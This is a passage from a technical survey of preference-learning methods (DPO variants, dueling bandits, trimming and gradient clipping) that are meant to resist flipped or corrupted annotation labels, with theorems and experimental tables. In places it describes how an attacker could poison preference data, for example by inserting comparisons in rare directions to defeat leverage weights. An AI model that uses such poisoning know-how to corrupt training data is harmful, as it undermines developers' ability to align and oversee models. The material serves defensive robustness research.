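The redescending losses give almost no weight to a strongly contradicted label, but no loss gets the sign of $\theta_2$ right. Conservative DPO comes closest because it is the only loss in the table that lowers the preference margin when the model becomes confident. Robust DPO multiplies the error by 60.

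### The assumptions behind the redescending guarantee

Fujisawa and colleagues derive the influence function of their divergence and find that a flipped comparison contributes its ordinary DPO gradient times an extra weight, $\sigma(m)^\gamma$. They state in a corollary that this contribution goes to zero as the reward of the response wrongly labelled worse goes to infinity and $m$ therefore goes to minus infinity. They also state that none of the existing DPO variants they examine has this property.

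Dr. DPO is one of those variants, but its formula contradicts the claim, since its weight $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$ also goes to zero. Their general formula for influence takes the gradient of the loss at a single flipped comparison. For one comparison the logarithm and the exponential in Dr. DPO cancel and leave the ordinary DPO loss, which may explain the discrepancy. (Their list also prints conservative DPO with a minus sign between its two terms, which would make it robust DPO times a constant.)

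The corollary assumes that the gradient of every response's log-probability has length at most some constant. In a model with fixed features, this assumption directly limits $v$. It rules out very long feature differences whatever the loss, so ordinary DPO also has a bounded pull. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes, so the same constant also has to cover the longest response in the data.

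With fixed features, the assumption conflicts with the limit in the corollary. The influence function is evaluated at the weights $\theta$ learned from clean data, which do not change, so if $v$ is bounded, the margin $\theta^\top v$ cannot go to minus infinity. If $v$ may grow, the corollary no longer applies. Its conclusion still holds along the reward direction but fails at right angles to it, as with the density power estimators in the previous section. In neural networks, margins are less closely tied to gradients, so the two conditions may be compatible.

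Bounding the length of $v$ also does not limit the other part of leverage, the inverse of the loss's curvature. The full influence function multiplies the pull by this inverse, but Fujisawa and colleagues omit it because it does not depend on the flipped comparison. For the existing losses, they assume that the curvature is positive in every direction, but not that it exceeds any fixed level. The curvature is close to zero in a direction that few comparisons share, so its inverse is very large there.

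A second assumption supports the claim that the method works when many labels are wrong. It requires the average of $\sigma(m)^\gamma$ over flipped comparisons to be close to zero at the true weights. With $\gamma = 2$, a flip contributes 0.0001 if 99% of honest annotators would have chosen the other response, 0.0625 if 75% would have, and 0.25 if the responses are equally good. The assumption therefore holds when the flipped comparisons had a clear winner, but not when they were close calls.

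### Why the guarantee covers only flips

In Fujisawa and colleagues' contamination model, a share $\varepsilon$ of the data consists of flipped comparisons whose prompts and responses come from the same distribution as those in the clean comparisons. The probability of a flip may depend on the prompt, so the model includes attackers who target particular prompts. It excludes attackers who insert comparisons with their own prompts or responses.

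They made this restriction because Wu and colleagues had proved ordinary DPO robust to noise in the responses. Wu and colleagues call this noise "pointwise", but in their experiments they added low-quality responses only to the earlier fine-tuning that produces the reference model and left the preference data unchanged. The noise still did harm. On movie reviews, the model with the cleaner reference earned clearly higher rewards until both models had moved far from their reference models.

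Wu and colleagues show that DPO's penalty for departing from the reference model is equivalent to searching for a better policy within a certain distance of it. A worse reference model requires a wider search, and so a smaller $\beta$. This result doesn't address how far a comparison with unusual responses can move the fit, so it can't justify excluding such comparisons.

A better argument for the restriction is that many developers choose the prompts and generate the responses themselves, and pay annotators only for labels, so flipped labels are the main risk. This argument doesn't extend to data collected from users or downloaded from third parties, who may also have written the prompts.

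### A theorem that includes the gradient

One recent result does take the length of the gradient into account. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, weight individual tokens within a comparison, and they derive the weights by minimizing an upper bound on the error that noisy labels cause in the training gradient. The best weight for a token is proportional to

$$\exp(-a\,\eta\,G),$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the comparison's label is flipped, $G$ is the length of the gradient of the token's contribution to the margin, and $a$ is a constant. A token's weighted gradient then has length proportional to $G\exp(-a\eta G)$, which is never more than $1/(e\,a\,\eta)$ however large $G$ becomes. This is the kind of limit that a function of the margin alone cannot provide, although it requires $\eta$ to be above zero and known.

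Because $\eta$ is unknown in practice and $G$ takes a lot of computation, Zhu and colleagues replace the product of the two with a proxy. They rank all token probabilities in a training batch and take the difference in percentile rank between the rejected response's token and the preferred response's token. Over 8,752 tokens, this difference correlated at 0.45 with the product.

The proxy does not preserve the limit. The rank difference lies between −1 and 1. With the published settings, the weight is $1.5\exp(-0.3 \times \text{difference})$, so it stays between 1.11 and 2.02. A token with an extremely long gradient therefore keeps at least 55% of the maximum weight.

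## Guarantees from giving high-leverage comparisons less weight

A weight computed from the feature difference can limit the influence of a long difference at right angles to the reward, which a loss that depends only on the margin cannot do. The clearest guarantee for such a weight comes from the theory of bandits, problems where an algorithm learns by repeatedly choosing among options. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a version close to reward modelling. In each of $T$ rounds, the algorithm receives a prompt, picks two responses and gets a label. An adversary who sees the pair and the true label may flip up to $C$ labels in total, but cannot change the features.

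### A cap on leverage

The fitted reward vector $\theta$ solves a weighted version of penalized logistic regression:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top v_i)\big)\,v_i = \lambda\theta, \qquad w_i = \min\left(1, \frac{\alpha}{s_i}\right), \qquad s_i = \sqrt{v_i^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} v_i}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i = \lambda I + \kappa\sum_{j<i} w_j v_j v_j^\top$ measures how much data the earlier rounds supply in each direction. Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty strength, and $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function over the margins that can occur. The square of $s_i$ has the same form as a leverage score, so $s_i$ is large when $v_i$ is long or points in a direction with little earlier data. Once $s_i$ exceeds the threshold $\alpha$, the weight $w_i$ shrinks in inverse proportion to $s_i$.

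The weight does not depend on the label or the residual, which makes it a Mallows-type weight, but Di and colleagues derive it differently. They approximate the variance of the model's predicted probability for a new comparison, show that it is at most $s_i^2$, and argue that feedback should be trusted less where the prediction is less certain. Unlike the usual Mallows weight, theirs depends on the order of the data, because $\Sigma_i$ contains only earlier comparisons. The first comparison in any direction may therefore get a low weight even if thousands of similar ones follow.

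Suppose there are $d = 2$ features, the true reward vector has length at most 1, and at most ten labels are flipped. Then $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ are valid choices, and the recommended threshold $\alpha = \sqrt d/(C\sqrt\kappa)$ is 0.447. If the first 10,000 comparisons all have $v = (1, 0)$, another comparison with the same $v$ has $s = 0.03$ and gets full weight. If the first coefficient is about 0.5, flipping that comparison's label moves the coefficient by about 0.0004.

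The first comparison with $v = (0, 1)$ has $s = 1$ and a weight of 0.447. Without the weight, this one label would set the second coefficient to ±0.40, with the sign depending on which response it favours. With the weight, the coefficient is ±0.20. The weight halves both the damage from a false label and what the model learns from a correct one. Later comparisons in the same direction get higher weights, and after about 56 of them the weight reaches 1.

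### Why the number of flips no longer multiplies the square root of time

A flip changes a comparison's pull by $w_i v_i$. Measured against the data collected so far, this change has length $w_i s_i$, which is never more than $\alpha$. Later data can only reduce it, so $C$ flips together contribute at most $\alpha C$. Di and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta_t-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma_t(\hat\theta_t-\theta^*)} \;\le\; \sqrt\lambda\,B + \alpha C + \sqrt{\frac{d\log((1+2T/\lambda)/\delta)}{\kappa}},$$

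where $\theta^*$ is the true reward vector and $B$ a limit on its length. The last term comes from ordinary disagreement among annotators. With the recommended threshold, $\alpha C$ equals $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$, which is no larger than that term apart from constants and logarithms.

The main theorem concerns regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best response both times in every round:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^T \big[(R_t^{\text{best}} - R_t^{(1)}) + (R_t^{\text{best}} - R_t^{(2)})\big] = \tilde O\left(\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa} + \frac{dC}{\kappa}\right).$$

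Here $R_t^{\text{best}}$ is the true reward of the best response in round $t$, $R_t^{(1)}$ and $R_t^{(2)}$ are the true rewards of the two chosen responses, and $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors.

Without weights, the same argument would give a much worse bound. The regret in one round is at most about $s_t$ times the estimation error, and the $s_t$ can add up to about $\sqrt{dT}$. Each flip could increase the estimation error by a constant, so $C$ flips would add a term proportional to $C\sqrt{dT}$ to the bound. With 10,000 rounds, the $\sqrt T$ factor multiplies each flip's contribution to the bound by 100.

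The weights remove this factor by keeping the estimation error independent of $C$. In exchange, the algorithm learns more slowly from down-weighted comparisons, but there cannot be many of these because the weighted sum of the $s_t^2$ is at most about $d/\kappa$ times a logarithm, just as the leverage scores in a regression add up to the number of coefficients. The loss in those rounds is therefore at most of order $dC/\kappa$.

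No algorithm can avoid this regret for every preference model of this type. To prove this, Di and colleagues consider $d$ possible responses, one of which is better than the rest. The adversary replaces the label with a coin toss the first $C$ times the best response appears. After $Cd/4$ rounds, at least half of the responses have appeared fewer than $C$ times, so the algorithm has no evidence about whether any of them is the best. The resulting lower bound, $\Omega((d\sqrt T + dC)/\kappa)$, matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses a linear link between reward differences and probabilities, not the logistic one.

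For the logistic function, $\kappa$ is about 0.1 when $B = 1$ but only about 0.00005 when $B = 5$. A refined algorithm in the same paper uses the local slope instead of $\kappa$, which removes $\kappa$ from the term that grows with $\sqrt T$. The corruption term still contains $\kappa$, because an adversary can wait to corrupt comparisons where the slope is near its minimum.

### What the corruption count means

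$C$ is the number of flipped labels, not their share of the data, and the developer must set an upper limit on it in advance. If the true number exceeds the limit, the guarantee no longer holds and regret can grow in proportion to $T$. A limit of $\sqrt T$ barely weakens the guarantee, since $dC$ is then no larger than $d\sqrt T$. That limit allows 100 flips in 10,000 rounds (1%), but only 1,000 in a million (0.1%).

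If a fixed share of labels is false, regret per round does not fall to zero. Ignoring constants, the bound is informative only when that share is below $\kappa/d$. This threshold shrinks as features are added, much like the breakdown limit of $1/(p+1)$ for Mallows estimators.

Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study honest but imperfect annotators who improve with practice. The annotators' errors shrink over time as $t^{\rho-1}$, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1, so they add up to about $T^\rho$. They prove that regret is still at least of order $d\max(\sqrt T, T^\rho)$, even if the algorithm knows $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.75$ and 10,000 rounds, the errors shrink to a tenth of their initial size, but their total of about 1,000 still exceeds $\sqrt T = 100$ and so sets the lower bound. Their setting differs from that of Di and colleagues because the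 errors shift the perceived reward instead of flipping labels, and the reward is a curved function of the response, so they say only that their result "hints" that such feedback is no easier to learn from than an adversary's.

Labels can also arrive late, which raises the leverage of those that have already arrived. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, uses the same weight against both problems. The features of a pair are known as soon as the algorithm has chosen it, so Oh computes the spread matrix from all chosen pairs, including those still waiting for labels. An adversary then cannot change the weights by holding labels back. In the usual analysis, which relies only on the labels that have arrived, the corruption count and the delay multiply each other. Here they add:

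$$\text{Regret}(T) = \tilde O\big(d(\sqrt T + C + D)\big).$$

$D$ is the mean delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary controls them. A total adversarial delay of 10,000 rounds therefore raises the bound about as much as 100 flips. The bound also holds when features become visible only after the choice, if the algorithm can learn to predict them quickly enough. When all features are visible from the start, a lower bound matches this upper bound in $T$, $C$ and the mean delay, but a gap of $\sqrt d$ remains for adversarial delays.

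### When features and labels may both be false

All these results assume that the features are correct. In the example above, an attacker who can insert comparisons could add 56 with $v = (0,1)$, and the later ones would get almost full weight. The second copy of the bad point defeated the weight $\sqrt{1-h}$ on the line through the origin in the same way, by changing the measure of what is unusual.

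Trimming methods address this case. In *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) analyse the method of repeatedly fitting a model and trimming the data that Mandal and colleagues later adopted for preferences. Their theory covers logistic regression. If an attacker changes a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels but no features, the error in the coefficients is at most of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, close to the best possible order of $\varepsilon$.

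The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be below a small constant, so it doesn't conflict with the 75–25 example, where trimming 25 comparisons out of 100 sent the coefficient to infinity. Trimming only the worst-fitting comparison leaves a 75–24 split and raises the coefficient from 1.10 to 1.14. This error of 0.04 is about the size of $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 0.046 at $\varepsilon = 1\%$.

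The proof bounds residuals and features separately. A false label that survives trimming must fit at least as well as every good observation the procedure dropped, so its residual cannot be too large. Its features come from the original sample. The theorem assumes this sample has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, so no small group of observations can have very large features in one direction.

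If the attacker also chooses the features, the second limit fails, and the likelihood of a label no longer helps identify corrupted points. Awasthi and colleagues therefore first rescale the features by their covariance matrix and filter them, as Mandal and colleagues do. The filter downweights or removes observations that add too much variance in some direction. After this step, the trimmed fit has the same error rate as before.

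The guarantee requires two strong assumptions, thin tails and a covariance matrix known in advance. Earlier methods that need only bounded moments have errors of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or 0.1 at 1% corruption. Loh also found that leverage weights allow weaker assumptions about the tails in linear regression with clean features.

### The coverage that joint corruption requires

For preference data, Mandal and colleagues replace the known covariance matrix with a robust estimate from a third of the dataset. Their guarantees are for the policy (the way of choosing responses) trained on the fitted reward. The strength of these guarantees depends on how well the data cover the feature space.

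| What the clean data must cover | Loss of reward, as a function of the corrupted share $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Every direction of the feature space | almost $\varepsilon$ |
| Every direction in which the target policy's responses differ from those in the data | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ |
| The same, and the target policy's average features must lie in well-covered directions | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ |

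The first condition rules out rare directions. If we treat each response as a single action with features of length at most 1, it requires the average of $(u^\top v)^2$ to be at least some $\xi \ge 5\varepsilon$ for every direction $u$ of length 1. The squared length of a feature difference is then at most 4. Dividing this among $d$ directions leaves at most $4/d$ for the least covered one, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most $0.8/d$. With 4,096 features, that is about two comparisons in 10,000, almost the same as the breakdown limit for Mallows estimators with that many coefficients.

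The second condition allows rare directions if the target policy makes little use of them. It depends on the ratio of how much responses vary under the target policy to how much they vary in the data, taken in the direction where this ratio is largest. In the earlier dataset, one comparison out of 10,000 involves a chemical formula. If half of the target policy's responses would contain a formula, the ratio is about 5,000. If one comparison in 10,000 is corrupt, the ratio times the share of corrupt comparisons is 0.5, and the fourth root of that is 0.84. Since the theorem multiplies this by further constants, it guarantees almost nothing. A target policy that never writes formulas would not have this problem.

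The theorem for the second condition also requires the number of comparisons to grow as $d^5/\varepsilon^3$. With ten features and 1% corruption, this is $10^{11}$ comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

Under the two weaker conditions, Mandal and colleagues keep all reward vectors that explain the data nearly as well as the best one, then look for a policy that does well compared with a reference policy even under the least favourable of these vectors. In a direction with almost no data, many rewards remain possible, so departing from the reference policy gains little in the worst case. This is safer than trusting a rare false label, but it also loses the information a correct label would have provided. The theory assumes linear rewards, and Mandal and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

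### Clipping the gradient of each comparison

Neural networks have no fixed $v$, but training software can compute the gradient of each comparison and shorten it if it is longer than a threshold $\tau$. With fixed features, the clipped pull is

$$\min\left(1-\sigma(m),\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)v.$$

When each comparison's gradient is clipped separately, its length never exceeds $\tau$, whatever the label or the direction of $v$. This is Schweppe's form of leverage weighting, with weight $1/\lVert v\rVert$. Many training programs instead clip the average gradient of a whole batch, which does not limit individual comparisons in this way because it shortens the contributions of good and bad comparisons by the same factor.

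Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, show that per-example gradient clipping of a linear model is equivalent to changing the loss, with a threshold that depends on the length of each example's feature vector. If all the lengths are equal, this gives the loss that R3M uses, a Huber-type logistic loss with a cap on the residual. They also prove that, for any cap, there is a dataset that a linear classifier can fit perfectly, but on which random label flips at a constant rate make the best fit under this loss no better than guessing.

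For example, suppose a large dataset contains four equally common kinds of comparison, with feature differences $(1, 0)$, $(0.02, 0.1)$ and, for both of the last two kinds, $(0.02, -0.02)$. The reward vector $(1, 0)$ ranks every pair correctly. Random noise then flips 10% of the labels in each kind.

| Fit | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Margin at $(0.02, -0.02)$ | Kinds ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
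| Ordinary logistic | 2.5 | 9.3 | −0.14 | 2 of 4 |
| Residual capped at 0.05 | 5.7 | 36 | −0.61 | 2 of 4 |
| Whole gradient clipped at length 0.05 | 75 | 6.9 | 1.36 | 4 of 4 |

The long comparisons determine the first coefficient, and their flipped labels keep it small. The short comparisons would have confident margins only if the first coefficient were much larger, so the fit uses the second coefficient instead. That helps the comparisons at $(0.02, 0.1)$ but reverses the ranking of the last two kinds. Capping all residuals equally doesn't change this, but clipping the whole gradient does, because it reduces the influence of the long comparisons much more than that of the short ones.

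The negative theorem therefore concerns a cap on the residual. It does not show that clipping the whole gradient fails whenever feature lengths differ, but one favourable example does not guarantee that such clipping works in general.

Menon and colleagues instead propose clipping the derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted probability, so that the loss levels off when the model strongly contradicts a label. They prove a limit on how much random flips can increase the excess loss of the best clean classifier. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) builds on the same distinction between clipping parameter and probability gradients. Clipping probability gradients handles unusual comparisons less well than clipping parameter gradients, because the cap again depends only on the margin.

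Clipping the whole gradient limits its length rather than the comparison's leverage, so it doesn't affect a short $v$, even one whose direction no other comparison shares. It may also fail to limit the final effect of a long $v$. The three unopposed false labels with $v = (0, 10)$ finish training with residuals of 0.002 and gradients of length 0.02. A clipping threshold of 1 slows their effect early in training, but the final coefficient is still 0.62.

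### Rare comparisons are also the most informative

Statisticians who can choose which data to collect often use optimal design. One common criterion, D-optimality, picks observations that increase the determinant of the spread matrix as much as possible, which shrinks the region of plausible coefficients. Adding a comparison at full weight multiplies the determinant of $\Sigma$ by

$$1 + \kappa s^2.$$

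The best pair to send to an annotator is therefore the one with the largest $s$, which is also the pair whose label gets the smallest leverage weight. In the earlier example with two features, adding another common comparison multiplies the determinant by 1.0001, while adding the first rare one multiplies it by 1.1. The rare comparison therefore increases the log-determinant about 950 times as much. Giving it a weight of 0.447 reduces its factor to 1.045, which removes more than half of the gain.

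Di and colleagues' algorithm chooses the pair with the highest sum of two estimated rewards plus a bonus proportional to $s$, so it favors uncertain comparisons, then gives their labels less weight. This works because it can return to the same direction in later rounds until the weight is back at 1. Developers can do the same if they can order more labels, but not with a fixed dataset.

The number of extra labels can be large. In the lower-bound argument, the algorithm needs on the order of $C$ comparisons for each of $d$ responses, because the adversary could target any one of them. By this count, protecting 4,096 separate directions against ten flipped labels would take about 41,000 comparisons.

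Until those labels exist, down-weighting also affects honest people whose prompts are unusual. If only a few annotators write in some language, their labels may have high leverage for that reason alone. Oh warns that such methods need careful calibration to avoid filtering out legitimate minority feedback as adversarial noise.

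## Experiments with randomly flipped labels

If an experimenter flips a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels at random, reward margins should shrink but keep their signs. Suppose annotators prefer the better of two responses with probability $p$. After the flips, the recorded label favours that response with probability

$$\frac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\frac12\right).$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this probability is 0.74. The best-fitting margin falls from 2.2 to 1.0, but the better response still has the higher reward. With unlimited data and a flexible model, ordinary training would therefore rank every pair correctly at any flip rate below one half. With limited data, flips also add random error, and a network can memorize individual wrong labels. Accordingly, the theorem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* predicts that noisy labels follow the same scaling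 trend as clean ones only if there are more comparisons.

### Ordinary reward models lose margin before accuracy

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models with the ordinary loss on Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains 160,800 comparisons of chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and left the 8,552 test comparisons unchanged. Training lasted one pass through the data, with five seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

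In a curve fitted to the results, the average margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.4 and 3.2 points. Accuracy fell much more slowly. DeBERTa lost 0.9 points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it lost 17.4 points and did no better than chance.

The formula above accounts for most of this difference. It also implies that every margin halves at a flip rate of 25% or less, which matches the result for DeBERTa but not for Gemma. A network may not reach the best fit in one pass. Wu also tested no rates between 30% and 50%, so Gemma's figure depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

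Wu interprets the smaller margin as a loss of signal that accuracy does not measure. But shrinking every margin by the same factor changes no ranking, so the margin alone is weak evidence of harm. Changes in the rankings are better evidence. At 10% flips, the model disagreed with the clean-label model on 11.3% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of the pairs changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two clean-label models would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips may not explain all of these changes.

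The flipped labels also made the models rely more on length. The Pearson correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. Wu claims a rise from 0.16 to 0.39 at 50% flips, but the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, and the Pearson correlation at 50% was only 0.15. The rise up to 30% may have occurred because length differs in nearly every comparison, so thousands of labels still determine its weight when flips have obscured rarer features.

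To test how flipped labels affect response selection, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selected the response each reward model scored highest. Selecting with the clean-label model raised the score by 0.335, while selecting with the model trained on 50% flipped labels did not raise it. A clean-label reward model also produced the scores used for this comparison, which favours the clean-label result.

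All these flip rates are in addition to errors already in the data. Wu notes that researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of HH labels.

### Random replacement of graded labels

Some datasets, such as HelpSteer2, record how strongly an annotator prefers a response. HelpSteer2's labels range from −3 to 3. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on this dataset, with some labels replaced by a level drawn at random. This is milder than flipping, because three of the seven levels still favour the right response. Replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of the preferences.

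| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (approximate) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

RewardBench and RM-Bench are public tests of reward-model accuracy. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% of labels flipped matches the clean baseline. This is true on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points, which may be partly chance. In a second test, they shifted 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels by one level, and the RewardBench scores were 0.828, 0.829, 0.808 and 0.846, with no clear trend. The model's resistance to these shifts is unsurprising, since a one-level shift can turn a weak preference into a tie but can never reverse it.

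Neither test includes a model trained with the ordinary binary loss, so they do not show whether the graded loss resists noise better.

### R3M on robots and language models

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* compares R3M, which lowers the cap on the residual, with the ordinary loss on three simulated robots. None of the three noise models flips labels at a constant rate. The closest to a constant rate draws each label from the Bradley-Terry model after dividing the true reward difference by a constant $\tau$, so most wrong labels are on pairs with similar true rewards. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of scores over ten seeds, where 1 is the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

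| Robot and noise | Ordinary loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, $\tau = 3$ | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 0.89 ± 0.12 |
| Ant, $\tau = 2$ | 0.67 ± 0.34 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| Ant, $\tau = 3$ | 0.53 ± 0.27 | 0.66 ± 0.23 |
| Hopper, $\tau = 2$ | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |

R3M does better in every row, but only the gap for Hopper exceeds two standard errors.

The reason R3M wins here is not obvious. The ordinary loss is the correct one for this noise, and with enough data it would learn the true reward divided by $\tau$. R3M exaggerates reward differences, which may partly undo that division. R3M also has an extra setting, $\lambda$, and the experimenters chose settings by the return of the resulting policies.

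A harsher noise model flips the labels on the pairs with the largest true reward differences. R3M did better in eight of nine such tests, but when a quarter of the labels were wrong, its highest score on any robot was 0.26.

In its language experiments, the same paper applies R3M to DPO with Llama-2 7B, on HH dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the responses to 800 prompts per task. R3M scored higher than DPO at every random flip rate, and its lead on summaries grew when labels were flipped. With the original labels, R3M's win rate was 64.1% against DPO's 59.9% for dialogue, and 62.1% against 57.7% for summaries.

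### Hölder-DPO on pairs with a clear winner

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on data in which flips are unusually easy to recognize. GPT2-large wrote continuations of movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers removed pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, then flipped 10% to 40% of the 10,000 training labels. At every flip rate, Hölder-DPO had a higher average reward over ten seeds than ordinary DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO.

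Removing close pairs helps because one label says little about whether someone flipped it. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the limit for a comparison that is equally likely to have a flipped or an unflipped label. Even a judge who knows the true margin $m$ will guess wrong with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|m|}}.$$

This is 50% at a margin of 0, 12% at 2 and 0.7% at 5.

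When 40% of the labels were flipped, Hölder-DPO with its default setting $\gamma = 2$ estimated a flip rate of 24%. Of the labels it flagged, 93% were flips, so it found about 55% of all flips. With $\gamma = 6$, it estimated a rate of 41% and found about 86% of the flips. However, a developer who does not know the true flip rate cannot tell which setting is better.

Detection was nearly perfect on a second dataset, Golden HH, with two small base models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. The preferred responses in Golden HH come from GPT-4, so thousands of comparisons probably share a feature that marks the winner. A flipped label would then contradict many other comparisons, whereas a high-leverage comparison has little or no other data to contradict it.

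The third test used OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages, with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the data. For Ministral-8B the win rates were 58.0% with DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 63.1% with Hölder-DPO. For the 12-billion-parameter NeMo they were 60.2%, 62.0% and 64.7%. Fujisawa and colleagues report no spread for these figures.

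### Symmetric losses and memorized labels

Nishimori and colleagues trained an image network to predict which of two handwritten digits is larger. They trained it on 10,000 pairs, using each pair 100 times. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
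| Unhinged (symmetric, unbounded) | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric, bounded) | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Ramp (symmetric, bounded) | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |

The logistic loss cost 15.9 points of accuracy at 20% flips, compared with 2.5 for Wu's DeBERTa model. Repetition is a likely reason, since DeBERTa saw each label once and had less opportunity to memorize the wrong ones. (Noisy test labels in HH also hide part of DeBERTa's loss.)

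All three symmetric losses have the same guarantee against flips at a constant rate, but the unhinged loss did much worse than the other two. The guarantee alone therefore does not explain why the sigmoid and ramp losses did well. Because these two losses level off, the network gains little by memorizing a label that strongly contradicts its prediction.

The gains were smaller in language-model tests. Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from HH and, separately, from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' responses with reference responses. With 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss had a higher win rate than DPO on both HH (82.1% against 79.6%) and UltraFeedback (60.7% against 55.5%). Robust DPO did no better than DPO on either dataset, even when given the true flip rate.

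The ten seeds in this experiment vary only the sampling of responses from the trained model. The significance tests therefore do not account for variation from retraining or from flipping a different set of labels.

### Several losses side by side

Luo and colleagues ran the broadest direct comparison, which included their own method, RW-DPO. RW-DPO gives each preference pair a weight from 1 (trust the label) to 0 (reverse it) and lowers the weight only if the model's prediction contradicts the label. It measures the strength of a contradiction by dividing the margins by a robust estimate of their spread. This resembles the scale estimate of an MM-estimator, but RW-DPO recomputes it after each round of fitting instead of fixing it in advance.

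The simulations used a linear reward and flip rates from 10% to 40%. Every method was tuned on clean validation data, and results were averaged over 12 settings with 100 repetitions each. The relative error is the distance between the fitted and true reward vectors, divided by the length of the true vector.

| Fit | Relative error | Angle to the true reward vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, correct labels | 0.162 | 8.6° |
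| Ordinary loss (DPO) | 0.632 | 21.9° |
| Trimmed logistic | 0.410 | 21.9° |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 21.9° |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 21.6° |
| Mean shift (the type of correction in R3M) | 0.393 | 21.6° |
| Copas | 0.385 | 21.4° |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 21.7° |

The robust methods reduce the relative error by 35% to 40%, but they improve the angle by half a degree at most. They mainly restore the length of the reward vector, which random flips had shortened, so the model's rankings would hardly change.

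The Copas fit uses the likelihood of labels that flip at a constant rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrive at the same likelihood, up to a constant, as a loss for reward models:

$$-\log\frac{e^m + a}{e^m+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the assumed flip rate. They report better results than earlier robust losses on several datasets, and they prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm. However, they assume that every clean comparison has one certain answer. The simulated annotators of Luo and colleagues sometimes disagree, and without any flips the Copas fit had a relative error of 0.311, almost twice the 0.162 of the ordinary loss.

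Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons. They used a separate reward model to compare the responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. The win rates below are means over three seeds, with standard deviations.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 ± 1.1 | 45.9 ± 1.0 | 41.7 ± 1.8 | 34.5 ± 0.2 |
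| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 ± 0.9 | 36.6 ± 0.8 | 29.9 ± 0.6 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 ± 0.6 | 46.6 ± 0.8 | 40.0 ± 1.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 ± 0.5 | 53.7 ± 0.6 | 54.2 ± 1.7 | 54.0 ± 1.8 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 ± 0.2 | 53.4 ± 1.2 | 53.7 ± 1.1 | 55.1 ± 2.9 |

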